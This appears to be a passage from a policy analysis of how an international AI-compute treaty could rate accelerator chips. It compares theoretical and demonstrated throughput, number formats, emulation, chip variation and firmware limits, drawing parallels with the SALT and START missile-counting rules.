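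Huawei's chips came closer to their peaks. *Ascend to Science* puts the 910C's 324 trillion at 85.5 percent of the matching peak, which implies a peak of about 379 trillion. That is suspiciously low for a 910C, which has two dies (pieces of silicon). *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives almost the same peak, 376 trillion, for the older 910B. The measurement probably covered only one of the 910C's dies, so a rating based on it would leave out about half the chip's capacity.

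*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) tested a single Ascend 910 die in a Huawei system that combines hundreds of them. On 8-bit matrix multiplication, the die reached 77.4 to 82.7 percent of its peak throughput, depending on the size and shape of the matrices.

The 910B has more than one theoretical peak. The 376 trillion figure is for a chip with 24 cores, but *AscSpMM* (2026) gives 313 trillion for the 910B3 variant. The ratio between the two figures is almost exactly 24 to 20, so the variant may have four fewer working cores. *Ascend to Science* measured 259 trillion on a 910B, which is 69 percent of the higher peak or 83 percent of the lower one.

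| Chip | Number format | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Best measured rate | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 989 | More than 620 | More than 63% |
| AMD MI300X | 16-bit | 1,307 | About 620 | 47% |
| Huawei 910C, probably one die | 16-bit | About 379 | 324 | 85.5% |
| Huawei 910B | 16-bit | 313 or 376 | 259 | 83% or 69% |
| Huawei Ascend 910, one die | 8-bit | Not given here | Not given here | 77.4–82.7% |

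The tests used different matrices and software, so small differences between the percentages mean little. None covered TPUs, the accelerators Google designs and largely runs in its own data centres. A demonstrated rating for those chips could depend heavily on what Google chose to release.

The 910B also shows why a treaty would need to define what counts as one type of chip, as SALT II did for missiles. The two versions of the 910B share a name but differ in speed by 17 percent. If a treaty counted them as one type, a test of the faster version would overrate every chip of the slower version.

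### Rating chips by tests or by design

Whether a treaty uses theoretical or demonstrated throughput matters because some chips get much closer to their theoretical peaks than others. If every chip achieved the same fraction of its peak, the choice would make little difference. Negotiators could raise or lower the ceiling to compensate, and each state's share would stay the same.

A stock of 100,000 MI300Xs counts as about 132,000 H100s by theoretical peak, but as fewer than 100,000 by the measured rates in the survey. A state with the AMD chips could fairly object that the theoretical rating uses up its allowance on performance its software cannot achieve. A demonstrated rating avoids this by counting only performance that someone has achieved on the chip. The Soviet Union made a similar argument in the START I negotiations, when it wanted a lower percentage in the throw-weight formula for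 its less efficient missiles.

The strength of this argument depends on how permanent the poor performance is. If better software raised the MI300X from 47 to 80 percent of its peak, its throughput would rise from 620 to about 1,046 trillion operations per second, giving the owner 69 percent more computing power without buying or altering any chips. A state could keep such software in reserve for break-out, and anyone relying on the lower demonstrated rating would have no warning.

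A theoretical rating already includes that reserve. It can be calculated without a test, so a state cannot lower it by refusing one. It also stays the same when software improves, so a software update would not push a state over its ceiling. But outsiders have to know the chip's design or trust its maker, and the rating ignores slow memory, which can keep a chip from using much of its arithmetic capacity. The January 2026 export rule and the draft treaty partly address the memory problem with separate memory limits.

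Negotiators could add a floor like START I's to a demonstrated rating, but its effect would depend heavily on the percentage chosen. A floor of 40 percent of the theoretical peak would not change the rating of any chip in the table. A floor of 80 percent would leave the 910C's rating unchanged but raise each MI300X's by about 426 trillion operations per second.

The theoretical peak is probably the safer basis for a ceiling meant to prevent break-out, because software can change much faster than inspectors can react. A demonstrated rating would be fairer for comparing how much useful work states can do today.

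### The closest match to a flight test

Of the four figures, the best single-operation rate is the most similar to the number of warheads a missile has been flight-tested with. Both come from tests of real hardware, under conditions the tester chose, and are meant to show the most that one chip or missile can do.

Both are also upper limits on everyday use. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* treats matrix-multiplication speed as an upper limit on the speed of a whole language model, because most of the model's work is matrix multiplication. The limit holds only if the test used the best available software and suitable matrices. Otherwise, the chip could later exceed it.

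The theoretical peak is more like the engineering estimate of how many reentry vehicles a missile could lift. The published figure resembles the owner's declared number, although a chip maker wants a high figure to impress customers and a state under a warhead ceiling wants a low one. The sustained training rate is closer to how a missile force would perform in war. That rate depends on the network, the model and the engineers as well as the chip, so the same chip could have a different rating in every data centre.

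Demonstrated throughput would be a less precise measure than the number of reentry vehicles a missile releases in a test, because the speed of a matrix multiplication can vary with cooling, power and the numbers in the matrices. Negotiators would have to write these conditions into the treaty, along with the length of the test, since a chip that runs at full speed for one second may slow down as it heats up.

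## Counting the best result in any number format

The missile treaties counted warheads without regard to their explosive power. Throughput figures similarly count a 4-bit multiplication and a 16-bit multiplication as one operation each, although the 16-bit one does more work. If a treaty rated accelerators by their best demonstrated result in any number format, its drafters would have to decide how to compare results in different formats.

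### Three readings of "any format"

"The best result in any format" could mean at least three things:

- The raw rate is the largest number of operations per second in any format, with no adjustment for bit length.
- The bit-weighted rate multiplies the speed in each format by its bit length and takes the largest product, as in the US TPP rating.
- The agreed-format rate is the speed in one format that the parties choose in advance.

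In an invented example, chip A reaches 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 2,000 at 8 bits and 6,000 at 4 bits. Chip B reaches 800 at 16 bits and 1,600 at 8 bits, and has no 4-bit units.

| Reading | Chip A | Chip B | One A counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 6,000 (at 4 bits) | 1,600 (at 8 bits) | 3.75 B |
| Bit-weighted rate | 6,000 × 4 = 24,000 | 1,600 × 8 = 12,800 | 1.875 B |
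| Agreed format, 16 bits | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25 B |

Suppose one state owns 1 million of chip A and another owns 1.5 million of chip B. The first state's total is 2.5 times the second's by raw rate, 1.25 times by bit-weighted rate, and 0.83 times in the agreed format, so which state is ahead depends on how the chips are rated. Under an equal ceiling, each state would want a low rating for its own chips, so the owner of chip A would argue for 16 bits and the owner of chip B for the raw rate.

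Both could point to real work that supports their case. Chip B runs a model stored in 4-bit numbers by treating them as 8-bit numbers, at its 8-bit speed of 1,600, so chip A is 3.75 times as fast on that model. On a model that needs 16-bit numbers, chip A is only 1.25 times as fast.

No job on these chips produces the ratio of 1.875. The bit-weighted rate is a compromise that gives a chip some credit for its speed in short formats but discounts that speed because each operation does less. The rate is the same in every format only if halving the bit length exactly doubles the speed. Chip B's speed does double, but chip A's triples between 8 and 4 bits.

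### Nvidia and Huawei data sheets

Real chips also depart from the pattern. The table compares Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator, with the fastest version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia, and the Ascend figures from a Huawei white paper, as reported by Lockwood, who runs a public reference site on computing hardware. All are theoretical peaks for dense arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second.

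| Format or rating | Rubin | Ascend 950DT | One Rubin counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 4,000 | 547 | 7.3 Ascends |
| 8-bit floating point | 17,500 | 1,034 | 16.9 Ascends |
| 4-bit floating point | 35,000 | 2,007 | 17.4 Ascends |
| Highest bit-weighted rate | 140,000 | 8,752 | 16.0 Ascends |

Rubin's speed more than quadruples between 16 and 8 bits, so its bit-weighted rate is highest in the shorter formats, while the Ascend's is highest at 16 bits. Lockwood explains that the Ascend's matrix units run four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, but the white paper's totals for a sister chip also include smaller vector units. The 950DT's numbers are consistent with those units adding about 60 trillion operations per second in every format, which would raise the 16-bit figure, the slowest, by the largest percentage.

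A state with Rubins would therefore want a ceiling counted in 16-bit operations. It could then own one Rubin for every seven Ascends on the other side, although each Rubin can perform about 17 times as many 4-bit operations as an Ascend.

Counting the best result in any format also changes how new chips compare with old ones. Nvidia's H100 has no 4-bit units, and its fastest dense rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. By the fastest rate in any format, an Ascend 950DT counts as slightly more than one H100. At 8 bits it counts as about half of one, which is how Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, describes it.

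Epoch AI rates chips by their dense 8-bit floating-point speed. Huawei's 910C lacks that format and would count as zero, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits instead. If the 910C's reported peak of 379 trillion operations per second covers only one of its two dies, the whole chip reaches about 758 trillion and counts as 0.77 of an H100. The 910C then has a higher rating than its successor.

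In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would mean quite different things under each reading:

| Reading | Rubins allowed | Ascend 950DTs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0 | 15 |
| Bit-weighted rate, as in the draft | 1 | 28 |
| Agreed format, 16 bits | 3 | 28 |

A limit on total operations raises the same question. If every operation counts equally, one Rubin at its theoretical peak would reach the draft's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 11 months at 4 bits, but in almost eight years at 16 bits.

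### Formats that only one maker supports

Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores numbers in blocks of 16. According to Nvidia, each block shares an 8-bit scale factor, and the whole table of numbers shares a second one. The block's scale factor adds half a bit per number, so each number takes up about 4.5 bits. At that length, Rubin's bit-weighted rate would be 157,500, an eighth higher than at four bits. A treaty that multiplies a chip's operation rate by bit length would have to specify whether shared scale factors count.

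The Ascend 950 uses a different 4-bit format, MXFP4, which recent Nvidia chips also support. The chip also supports HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, which the company claims is nearly as precise as 16-bit numbers and about as efficient as other 8-bit formats. If so, another state could argue for counting HiF8 at 16 bits, which would nearly double the chip's rating. Huawei could reply that HiF8 numbers are eight bits long. Rivals also couldn't repeat a HiF8 test on their own chips.

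Huawei plans to add its own 4-bit format, HiF4, with the Ascend 960, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. That chip is due in 2027, so a treaty that listed every qualifying format by name in 2026 could be out of date within a year.

Chipmakers can also reduce support for a format. Nvidia says a rack of 72 GB200-generation chips performs up to 720,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers. For a rack of the next version, GB300, it lists only 24,000 trillion, a thirtieth as much. Nvidia's preliminary figure for Rubin is 250 trillion per chip. Lockwood lists 919 trillion, 3.7 times as much, for one version of Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which uses the same processor die as the 950DT.

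Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. If these were all the two models compared here, the companies' total output in 8-bit integer operations would be almost equal. By Epoch AI's method, Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The real mix of chips is different, but the example shows that comparing chips in an agreed format can be badly misleading once one maker has largely stopped supporting that format.

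Chips with the same product name can also have different ratings. The 950DT comes in three versions, with 28, 32 or 36 matrix cores. Huawei lists 12.48 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for a server with eight of them, or 1,560 trillion each. For a cabinet of 64, it lists 114.1 quadrillion, or about 1,783 trillion each. The fastest version, at 2,007 trillion, is 29 percent faster than the chips in the server, a wider gap than between the two versions of the 910B.

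### Which short formats work for training

Short number formats matter most to a ceiling if developers can use them to train new models. Running a finished model in a short format is easier than training one. Nvidia claims that models running in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, often lose less than about 1 percent of accuracy compared with 8 bits, but that estimate covers only this format.

Other 4-bit formats can do much worse. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues found in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* that accuracy collapsed with 4-bit integers but not with HiF4. At 8 bits, integers worked well for numbers in a narrow range, while floating-point formats were better for numbers that varied widely. Two chips with the same 4-bit speed may therefore not run the same model equally well.

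Training is harder because it makes many small adjustments, which rounding can distort. A common 4-bit format has no value between 2 and 3, so rounding 2.25 to the nearest value always gives 2, and the same error can build up over a long training run. A program can instead round 2.25 up to 3 a quarter of the time and down to 2 otherwise, which makes the average correct but each result noisier.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (September 2025) reported what it called the first successful 4-bit training of models with billions of parameters, the stored numbers that training adjusts. The runs used trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read. Accuracy was comparable to that of 8-bit training.

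A later comparison shows how much this depends on the method. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues at Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat trained two models on up to a trillion tokens each. One had 8 billion parameters, and the other had 30 billion but used only about 3 billion for any one token. The researchers measured how far each run's prediction error exceeded that of the same model trained at 16 bits.

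With their best method, the gap was under 1.2 percent for the smaller model and under 0.81 percent for the larger one. Much of the improvement over Nvidia's earlier method came from handling rounding errors better. Their program randomly mixed numbers together before rounding them and then corrected the scale, which kept the average correct with less noise than random rounding alone.

But the researchers kept the last 15 percent of each model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) at 16 bits. When they ran every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Earlier researchers had trained small models for short periods without any 16-bit layers, so the problem appeared only at larger scale.

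Those few layers have a large effect on speed. Suppose they account for 15 percent of the arithmetic and everything runs at its theoretical peak. Rubin's average speed is then

1 ÷ (0.85/35,000 + 0.15/4,000) ≈ 16,200 trillion operations per second

This is less than half its 4-bit peak, and slightly less than the 17,500 it would reach with every layer at 8 bits. Nvidia's older B300 gains more from the same method. By Lockwood's figures, its speed would be about 7,850, compared with 4,500 at 8 bits. Keeping the sensitive layers at 8 bits instead of 16 would raise Rubin's average to about 30,400, but Agrusa and colleagues did not report such a run.

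The raw rate therefore probably overstates how fast Rubin can train a model today, by a factor of about two. A better training method could shrink that factor without new hardware.

It is also hard to show quickly that a format works. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. A short demonstration of 4-bit training would therefore show little about whether a long run would succeed, whereas observers can count a missile's reentry vehicles on a single flight. Several earlier studies trained models in MXFP4, the Ascend 950's 4-bit format, but Agrusa and colleagues' long runs all used NVFP4, so they don't directly show how well MXFP4 works.

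### Emulating long formats with short ones

A chip can also perform high-precision arithmetic on units that handle only short numbers. Scientific programs often need 64-bit numbers, but AI programs rarely do, and Nvidia has removed much of the hardware for 64-bit arithmetic. According to Lockwood, 64-bit speed fell from 37 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's B200 to 1.2 trillion on the B300, while dense 4-bit speed rose from 9,000 trillion to 14,000 trillion.

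The main technique for making up the difference is the Ozaki scheme, which *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) describes in three steps. The program cuts each long number into short slices, multiplies the slices without any rounding error, and adds up the results. Multiplying 3,847 by 2,163 works the same way with two-digit slices:

- 38 × 21 = 798, which counts 10,000 times
- 38 × 63 + 47 × 21 = 3,381, which counts 100 times
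- 47 × 63 = 2,961, which counts once

The total is 7,980,000 + 338,100 + 2,961 = 8,321,061, which is exact. Splitting each number into two slices takes four multiplications, and splitting each into ten would take up to 100.

A second version of the scheme uses remainders instead of slices. To multiply 12 by 15, a program can divide both by 7, 9 and 11 and keep only the remainders: 5, 3 and 1 for 12, and 1, 6 and 4 for 15. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 5, 0 and 4. The only positive whole number below 693 (7 × 9 × 11) that leaves those remainders is 180. Each divisor needs only one multiplication, so the number of multiplications grows more slowly than with slices as the numbers get longer.

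Emulating 64-bit arithmetic on short-format units is already practical. According to *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025), Mukunoki and colleagues were the first to show 64-bit accuracy on Nvidia's short-format units, and a later version by Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura did more work per watt than real 64-bit hardware. Nvidia's preliminary figures for Rubin list 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second in hardware and 200 trillion, about six times as many, for matrix multiplication with emulation.

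A chip can therefore sometimes exceed its theoretical peak in a given format. A treaty that rated chips by their hardware figure for 64-bit numbers would count Rubin at a sixth of its real speed. A demonstrated rating would include the emulation, and a new software release could raise the rating of every chip of that type.

Emulation can also change the result for 8-bit integers, where Rubin looks so slow. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) shows that 4-bit units can exactly reproduce the results of 8-bit integer units. Doubling the values of the 4-bit format gives the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, and their negatives. Adding multiples of 13 to these values gives every whole number, including missing ones such as 5, which is −8 + 13.

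In a straightforward version, an 8-bit integer needs up to three such digits, so multiplying two of these integers takes up to nine digit multiplications. At a ninth of its 4-bit peak, Rubin could perform almost 3,900 trillion 8-bit integer multiplications per second, about 15 times its hardware figure, not counting the work of combining the results. On this rough estimate, the Ascend's apparent lead disappears.

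An agreed format of 16 bits might have a milder version of the same weakness. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by cutting each into two 8-bit slices takes four 8-bit multiplications, and Rubin's 8-bit units are 4.4 times as fast as its 16-bit units. Emulation could in principle match the 16-bit units, although the extra steps might use up the gain.

The other two readings are safer from emulation. It cannot increase the raw rate, because each long operation takes several short ones. Nor is it likely to increase the bit-weighted rate. If a chip performs *R* operations per second at *b* bits and needs *k* of them to emulate one operation at *B* bits, the two bit-weighted rates are

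hardware: *R* × *b*

emulated: (*R* ÷ *k*) × *B*

The emulated rate is higher only if *k* is less than *B* ÷ *b*. A program emulating 64-bit operations with 4-bit ones would have to use fewer than 16 short operations for each long one to raise the rate. Rubin's published figures imply about 175 if the emulation uses 4-bit units, or 88 if it uses 8-bit units. Its emulated 64-bit speed gives a bit-weighted rate of 12,800, less than a tenth of the 140,000 it has without emulation.

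### One-bit and two-bit arithmetic

A format could also be so short that it is very fast but nearly useless for most models. In one-bit arithmetic, each number is either +1 or −1. Multiplying two of them only requires checking whether they match, which takes very little circuitry, so a designer could fit a huge number of one-bit units onto a chip.

Suppose a maker adds one-bit units to the invented chip B. The resulting chip C performs 100,000 trillion one-bit operations per second and matches chip B in every other format. By raw rate, chip C counts as 62.5 of chip B. Weighting by bit length reduces this to 7.8, which still far overstates chip C's value to an owner who wants to train ordinary models. If both chips are rated in an agreed 16-bit format, they count the same.

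Two-bit units cause a smaller version of the problem. If chip C instead performed 30,000 trillion two-bit operations per second, it would count as 18.75 chip Bs by raw rate and 4.7 by bit-weighted rate.

The one-bit units could still do some useful work by emulating 8-bit operations. An 8-bit multiplication breaks into 64 one-bit ones, so the 100,000 trillion one-bit operations amount to at most about 1,560 trillion 8-bit operations. That is roughly what chip B's 8-bit units provide. The added units might at best double chip C's 8-bit speed, which is far less than either rating implies.

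Negotiators could count only formats that someone has used to train a model of an agreed size, with an error close enough to that of 16-bit training. NVFP4 would probably qualify, at least for most of a network's layers, but a new one-bit format would not until someone had trained such a model in it. The list of formats would have to change as training methods improve. If a state found a way to train with shorter numbers and kept it secret, it would have computing power that did not count toward the ceiling.

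### A warhead count or a choice of warhead size

The closest missile parallel to choosing a number format is the Navy's choice between eight large warheads and twelve small ones on Trident II. The twelve-warhead version rates 50 percent higher by warhead count, but the eight-warhead version rates more than three times as high by total explosive power, with 3,800 kilotons against 1,200.

The raw rate resembles the warhead count, and the bit-weighted rate resembles total explosive power. Rating chips in an agreed 16-bit format is like counting only large warheads.

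So choosing a number format is more like choosing a warhead size than counting warheads. A chip that performs 35,000 trillion short operations per second is nine times as fast as it is at 16 bits. That extra speed comes from lower precision, not from more of the same computing power, and it is useful only for work that tolerates short numbers.

The parallel has two limits. A program can combine short operations to produce exactly the same result as a long one, whereas the Navy could not combine twelve small warheads into one large one. A chip can also change format from one program to the next, so a rating meant to limit break-out has to cover every format its owner could use.

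The bit-weighted rate, restricted to formats that work for training, is probably the best of the three readings for that purpose. Emulation barely affects it, and one-bit units would not inflate it. It would still have to be checked against real training speeds. Rubin's rating is 140,000 at both 8 bits and 4, so negotiators could rate that chip without resolving the dispute over 4-bit training. The B300's rating would rise by more than half, from 36,000 at 8 bits to 56,000 at 4, if the 4-bit format were allowed.

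## Counting the best result in any configuration

Under a bit-weighted rating, one Rubin counts as 3.9 of Nvidia's B300s at 8 bits, or 2.5 if 4-bit formats count too. The measured difference in training speed is smaller. The MLPerf training tests, a standard set from the industry consortium MLCommons, time how long a group of chips takes to train a given model. In results Nvidia (2026) published in November, Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per chip as the B300-class chips in Nvidia's GB300 racks across seven tests.

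Rubin is new, and its software will probably improve. But a chip's speed also depends on its configuration: its clock, its power supply, which of its parts are switched on, and the memory, links and software around it. If a treaty counts the best result in any configuration, its drafters have to decide which configurations an owner could really use on every chip.

### What an owner can change

The table lists the main variables. Firmware is the built-in software that controls a chip. Many of the answers are inferences, because no treaty has had to classify these settings.

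| Variable | Can the owner reverse a change? | Could an outsider see it? | Could every chip of the type run this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Yes, in seconds | Not without access to the chip | Nearly, within the normal range; above it, only the better chips |
| Power limit | Yes, in seconds | Only with meters inside the building | Yes, if the building can supply the power and remove the heat |
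| Cooling | Yes, but refitting a building is slow | Ordinary equipment shows up in satellite images | Yes with air or water, no with extreme cooling |
| Disabled cores | Depends on how the maker disabled them | Only by examining sample chips | Only if the disabled cores work |
| Firmware limits | Usually | Not reliably, even on site | Yes |
| Sparse arithmetic | Yes, from one program to the next | No | Yes, but only for models with enough zeros |
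| Memory | Rarely, because it is part of the chip's package | Only by examining sample chips | Yes, if all have the same memory |
| Links between chips | Yes, with new equipment or firmware | Inspectors could see cables, but not a firmware limit | Yes, if the owner buys the equipment |

A chip's owner can change its clock speed and power limit quickly, and outsiders would find the change hard to detect. Baker and colleagues suggest putting power meters in data centres, or using the chips' security features to log their activity. They expect that states could get round both methods until researchers solve several problems, such as predicting how much power a given job should draw. For now, if negotiators gave a chip a lower rating because it ran at a low clock speed, they would be trusting the owner not to raise it.

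Sparse arithmetic is easy to switch on, but a treaty could leave skipped operations out of the rating, as the US formula for TPP does.

Memory and links affect the speed of training even when the arithmetic units stay the same. Nvidia attributes the GB300's lead over the older GB200 to more memory and a larger power budget. With more memory, a chip can store results it would otherwise have to recalculate. Developers can also split a model across fewer chips, which then spend less time waiting for each other.

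A test on a single chip would miss any limit on the links between chips, and such limits are common in proposed agreements. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would restrict the bandwidth or delay of connections.

### How alike are chips of one type?

If one missile has flown with ten reentry vehicles, another of the same type can presumably carry ten. Chips are less uniform. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that small manufacturing differences change how fast each chip's clock can run and how much current it leaks. Because of these differences, the chips' power controls make some chips run faster than others.

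Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, tested more than 90 percent of the chips in each of five American computing clusters. The largest cluster had 27,648 chips, and all the chips within a cluster were the same model. When the chips multiplied large matrices, the spread between the fastest and slowest, excluding outliers, was 7 to 9 percent of the median time. Some outliers took up to 1.5 times as long as the median chip.

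The spread was 22 percent for training an image-recognition model but only 1 percent for a program that depended mostly on memory. On one cluster, every chip had a maximum clock setting of 1,530 megahertz, but the chips ran at 1,300 to 1,440. Differences in running time closely matched differences in clock speed and were much less closely related to temperature. Clusters with water or oil cooling had a narrower range of temperatures but a similar spread in speed, so negotiators could not make chips uniform by requiring better cooling.

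These were older chips from Nvidia and AMD. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that the variation is growing as transistors shrink, so it may be larger in current chips.

Suppose the fastest ordinary chip is 4.5 percent faster than the median one, which is half of a 9 percent spread. Rating 1.5 million chips by the fastest would then overstate their total computing power by the equivalent of 67,500 median chips. This is similar to the phantom warheads in the Trident II debate.

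An unusually fast chip adds even less to a large training run, because the chips often have to finish each step together. *PAL* (2024) points out that the slowest chip then determines the speed of the whole group. If one chip in a group of 1,000 takes 1.5 times as long as the others, the group runs at two-thirds of its normal speed until the operator replaces that chip.

Makers reduce the variation through binning, which means testing each chip after manufacture and selling the better ones as a faster product. A treaty could count each product as a separate type, so that testing the 36-core Ascend 950DT would not raise the rating of the 28-core version. Some variation would remain, because the chips that Sinha and colleagues compared had already been binned and still varied.

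The interchangeability premise fails for record attempts. Overclockers, hobbyists who run chips faster than the maker recommends, look for an unusually good chip and may cool it with liquid nitrogen, at about −196 °C. Suppose one of them gets a single sample of the invented chip B, which has a bit-weighted rating of 12,800, to run 30 percent faster for a minute. If that result counted, the rating would rise to 16,640, and a state with 1.5 million of these chips would have a total of 24.96 billion. Under a ceiling of 20 billion, the state would have to remove about 298,000 chips because of a speed it could never reach across its data centres.

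SALT II also counted a missile load after a single flight, but a state that had flown a heavy load once could have put it on its other missiles if it had time to refit them.

### Parts that makers switch off

Large chips often have a few flaws, so designers include spare cores and makers disable the faulty ones. Nvidia's full H100 design has 144 processor blocks, and the fastest standard version uses 132 of them. If an owner could switch on the other 12, the chip's performance would rise by about 9 percent at the same clock speed. On many chips, some of those 12 don't work, so a rating based on the full design would be too high.

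Chipmakers sometimes disable working parts too, to fill orders for a cheaper product. In 2009 some buyers of AMD desktop processors switched on cores that AMD had disabled, though not all of those cores worked.

Under START I, a country had to destroy a missile's warhead platform to get the larger reductions in the number of warheads counted for that missile. There is a similar case for giving a lower rating to a chip with fewer cores or less memory than related chips, because nobody can add the missing parts later. A limit set by a fuse, a tiny connection that the maker breaks on purpose, can also be permanent, but only if the chip's circuits enforce it directly. If firmware checks the fuse and then applies the limit, someone who alters the firmware may be able to remove the limit.

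Nvidia's attempt to discourage cryptocurrency mining shows how weak a software limit can be. In February 2021 the company halved the speed at which its new RTX 3060 graphics card could mine Ethereum, to keep the cards available for gamers. By mid-March an official Nvidia software release had undone the limit, as Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* reports that Nvidia admitted the mistake, after earlier claims that several layers of security protected the limit.

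Nvidia put a mining limit on more of its cards in May 2021. A year later NiceHash, a mining software company, announced that it could fully remove the limit on some of them, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). These were consumer cards, and Nvidia could probably design a stronger limit for a treaty. But a state preparing for break-out would have more resources than a mining company, and might have the chip maker's help.

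It also matters how quickly an owner can remove a limit from the whole stock. If a crew needs a day to refit one missile, ten crews need ten days for 100 missiles, and satellites may detect the work. The owner of 100,000 chips could send new firmware to all of them overnight, and no one outside would see it happen.

US export controls have already distinguished between limits that a chip's owner can reverse and limits that the owner cannot. The October 2022 rule covered AI chips whose connections ran, or could be programmed to run, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with a version of its A100 for China that had slower connections, and said that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the threshold.

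A treaty could use the same test for throughput. A chip with a throughput limit would get a lower rating only if removing the limit required physical work on each chip, and if inspectors could confirm the limit on samples they chose. Firmware limits would probably fail this test today. They might pass if the on-chip security features that Baker and colleagues describe become reliable, since some chips already check that their firmware is genuine before they start.

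### When one result changes every chip's rating

Suppose a state owns 1.5 million of chip B, each with a demonstrated rating of 12,800. Its total is 19.2 billion. Under a ceiling of 20 billion, it could add another 62,500 chips. Then a software update shows that chip B can run 10 percent faster. The new rating applies at once to every chip already installed:

new rating: 12,800 × 1.10 = 14,080

new total: 1,500,000 × 14,080 = 21.12 billion

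chips to remove: (21.12 billion − 20 billion) ÷ 14,080 ≈ 79,500

The state has to give up about 79,500 chips, although it has added none. Any gain above about 4.2 percent would have put it over the ceiling.

The missile treaties avoided this problem by fixing a rating for each missile type and then banning tests that exceeded it. An equivalent rule for chips would ban faster software, but developers write faster software for ordinary commercial reasons, and inspectors could hardly enforce the ban.

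Real software gains are often larger than 10 percent. In June 2026 Nvidia reported that the GB300 had become 27 percent faster in three months at training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model. Its speed rose from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip, with no change to the chips. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* gives a figure of 1,088 trillion from November 2025.

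If a treaty had rated chips by their sustained training speed on this model, the GB300's rating would have risen by more than half in about seven months. A state that had only GB300s and was exactly at its ceiling in November would have had to remove a third of them by June.

Software also makes chips faster at running finished models. Nvidia compared GB300 results from April 2026 with results from six months earlier. The figures are tokens per second per chip:

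| Model and task | Earlier result | April 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, live requests | 2,907 | 8,064 | 177% |
| DeepSeek-R1, work in batches | 5,842 | 9,821 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, live requests | 170 | 259 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, work in batches | 224 | 271 | 21% |

Over the same six months, the demonstrated speed of the same type of chip rose by 21 percent or 177 percent, depending on the test. The largest gain came from Nebius, a cloud company that uses Nvidia's chips, so a chip's customers, and not only its maker, can raise its demonstrated speed.

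Software has also raised the results of other makers' chips. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) puts the software gains on unchanged AMD hardware at about 20 percent, compared with 20 to 85 percent for Nvidia. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that software improved Intel's results by up to 36 percent from one round to the next.

Nvidia made the GB200 up to 1.4 times as fast at training between two rounds of MLPerf, partly by switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. If a treaty had already rated the chip in its fastest number format, that part of the gain might not have changed the rating.

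A rating based on the best single matrix multiplication would probably also rise more slowly than one based on training. Many of the changes Nvidia's engineers made to DeepSeek-V3 training reduced waiting, which doesn't make one multiplication on one chip faster. The engineers removed delays caused by the ordinary processors that direct the accelerators, sent data between chips while the chips were calculating, and divided the work more evenly.

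The GB300's theoretical peak did not change. Its training speed in June was about 37 percent of the 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second that Lockwood lists for the B300, so in principle software could still more than double that speed.

Drafters could soften the effect of re-rating by setting a cut-off date, like the one in SALT II, after which ratings would not rise. Real computing power would then gradually exceed the ceiling. Drafters could instead update the ratings once a year and give owners time to remove chips. This would make compliance easier, but a state could use the extra speed during the delay.

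### Which results should count

A demonstrated rating needs conditions that exclude freak results but still capture what an owner could do across a data centre.

Requiring repeated runs is the easiest condition to set. Sinha and colleagues ran each chip once to warm it up, timed 100 matrix multiplications, and repeated the test on other days over several weeks. They generally used medians, so one lucky run had little effect. But the differences between chips persisted from day to day, and *PAL* notes that slow chips stay slow. Fast chips probably stay fast too, so repeated runs would do little to exclude a hand-picked chip.

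Choosing several chips at random deals with that problem. Suppose one chip in 100 is exceptionally fast, and inspectors pick five and take the median speed. About 5 percent of such tests will include an exceptional chip, but it affects the rating only if at least three of the five are exceptional, which has a chance of about one in 100,000. The inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves, from those installed, since an owner who wanted a low rating could hand over five slow ones.

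MLPerf results average over many chips. Nvidia calculates its per-chip figures by dividing a system's total by its number of chips, although per-chip speed is not a primary measure of the benchmark. One unusual chip has little effect on the average over a 72-chip rack, but someone could still choose an unusually fast rack to test.

Requiring ordinary cooling would exclude records set with liquid nitrogen. Drafters would have to define "ordinary", perhaps as the temperatures and power limits in the maker's specifications. The maker could then lower the rating by publishing cautious specifications. A safer rule would use the best cooling and the highest power limit found in any large data centre, because an owner could copy those elsewhere.

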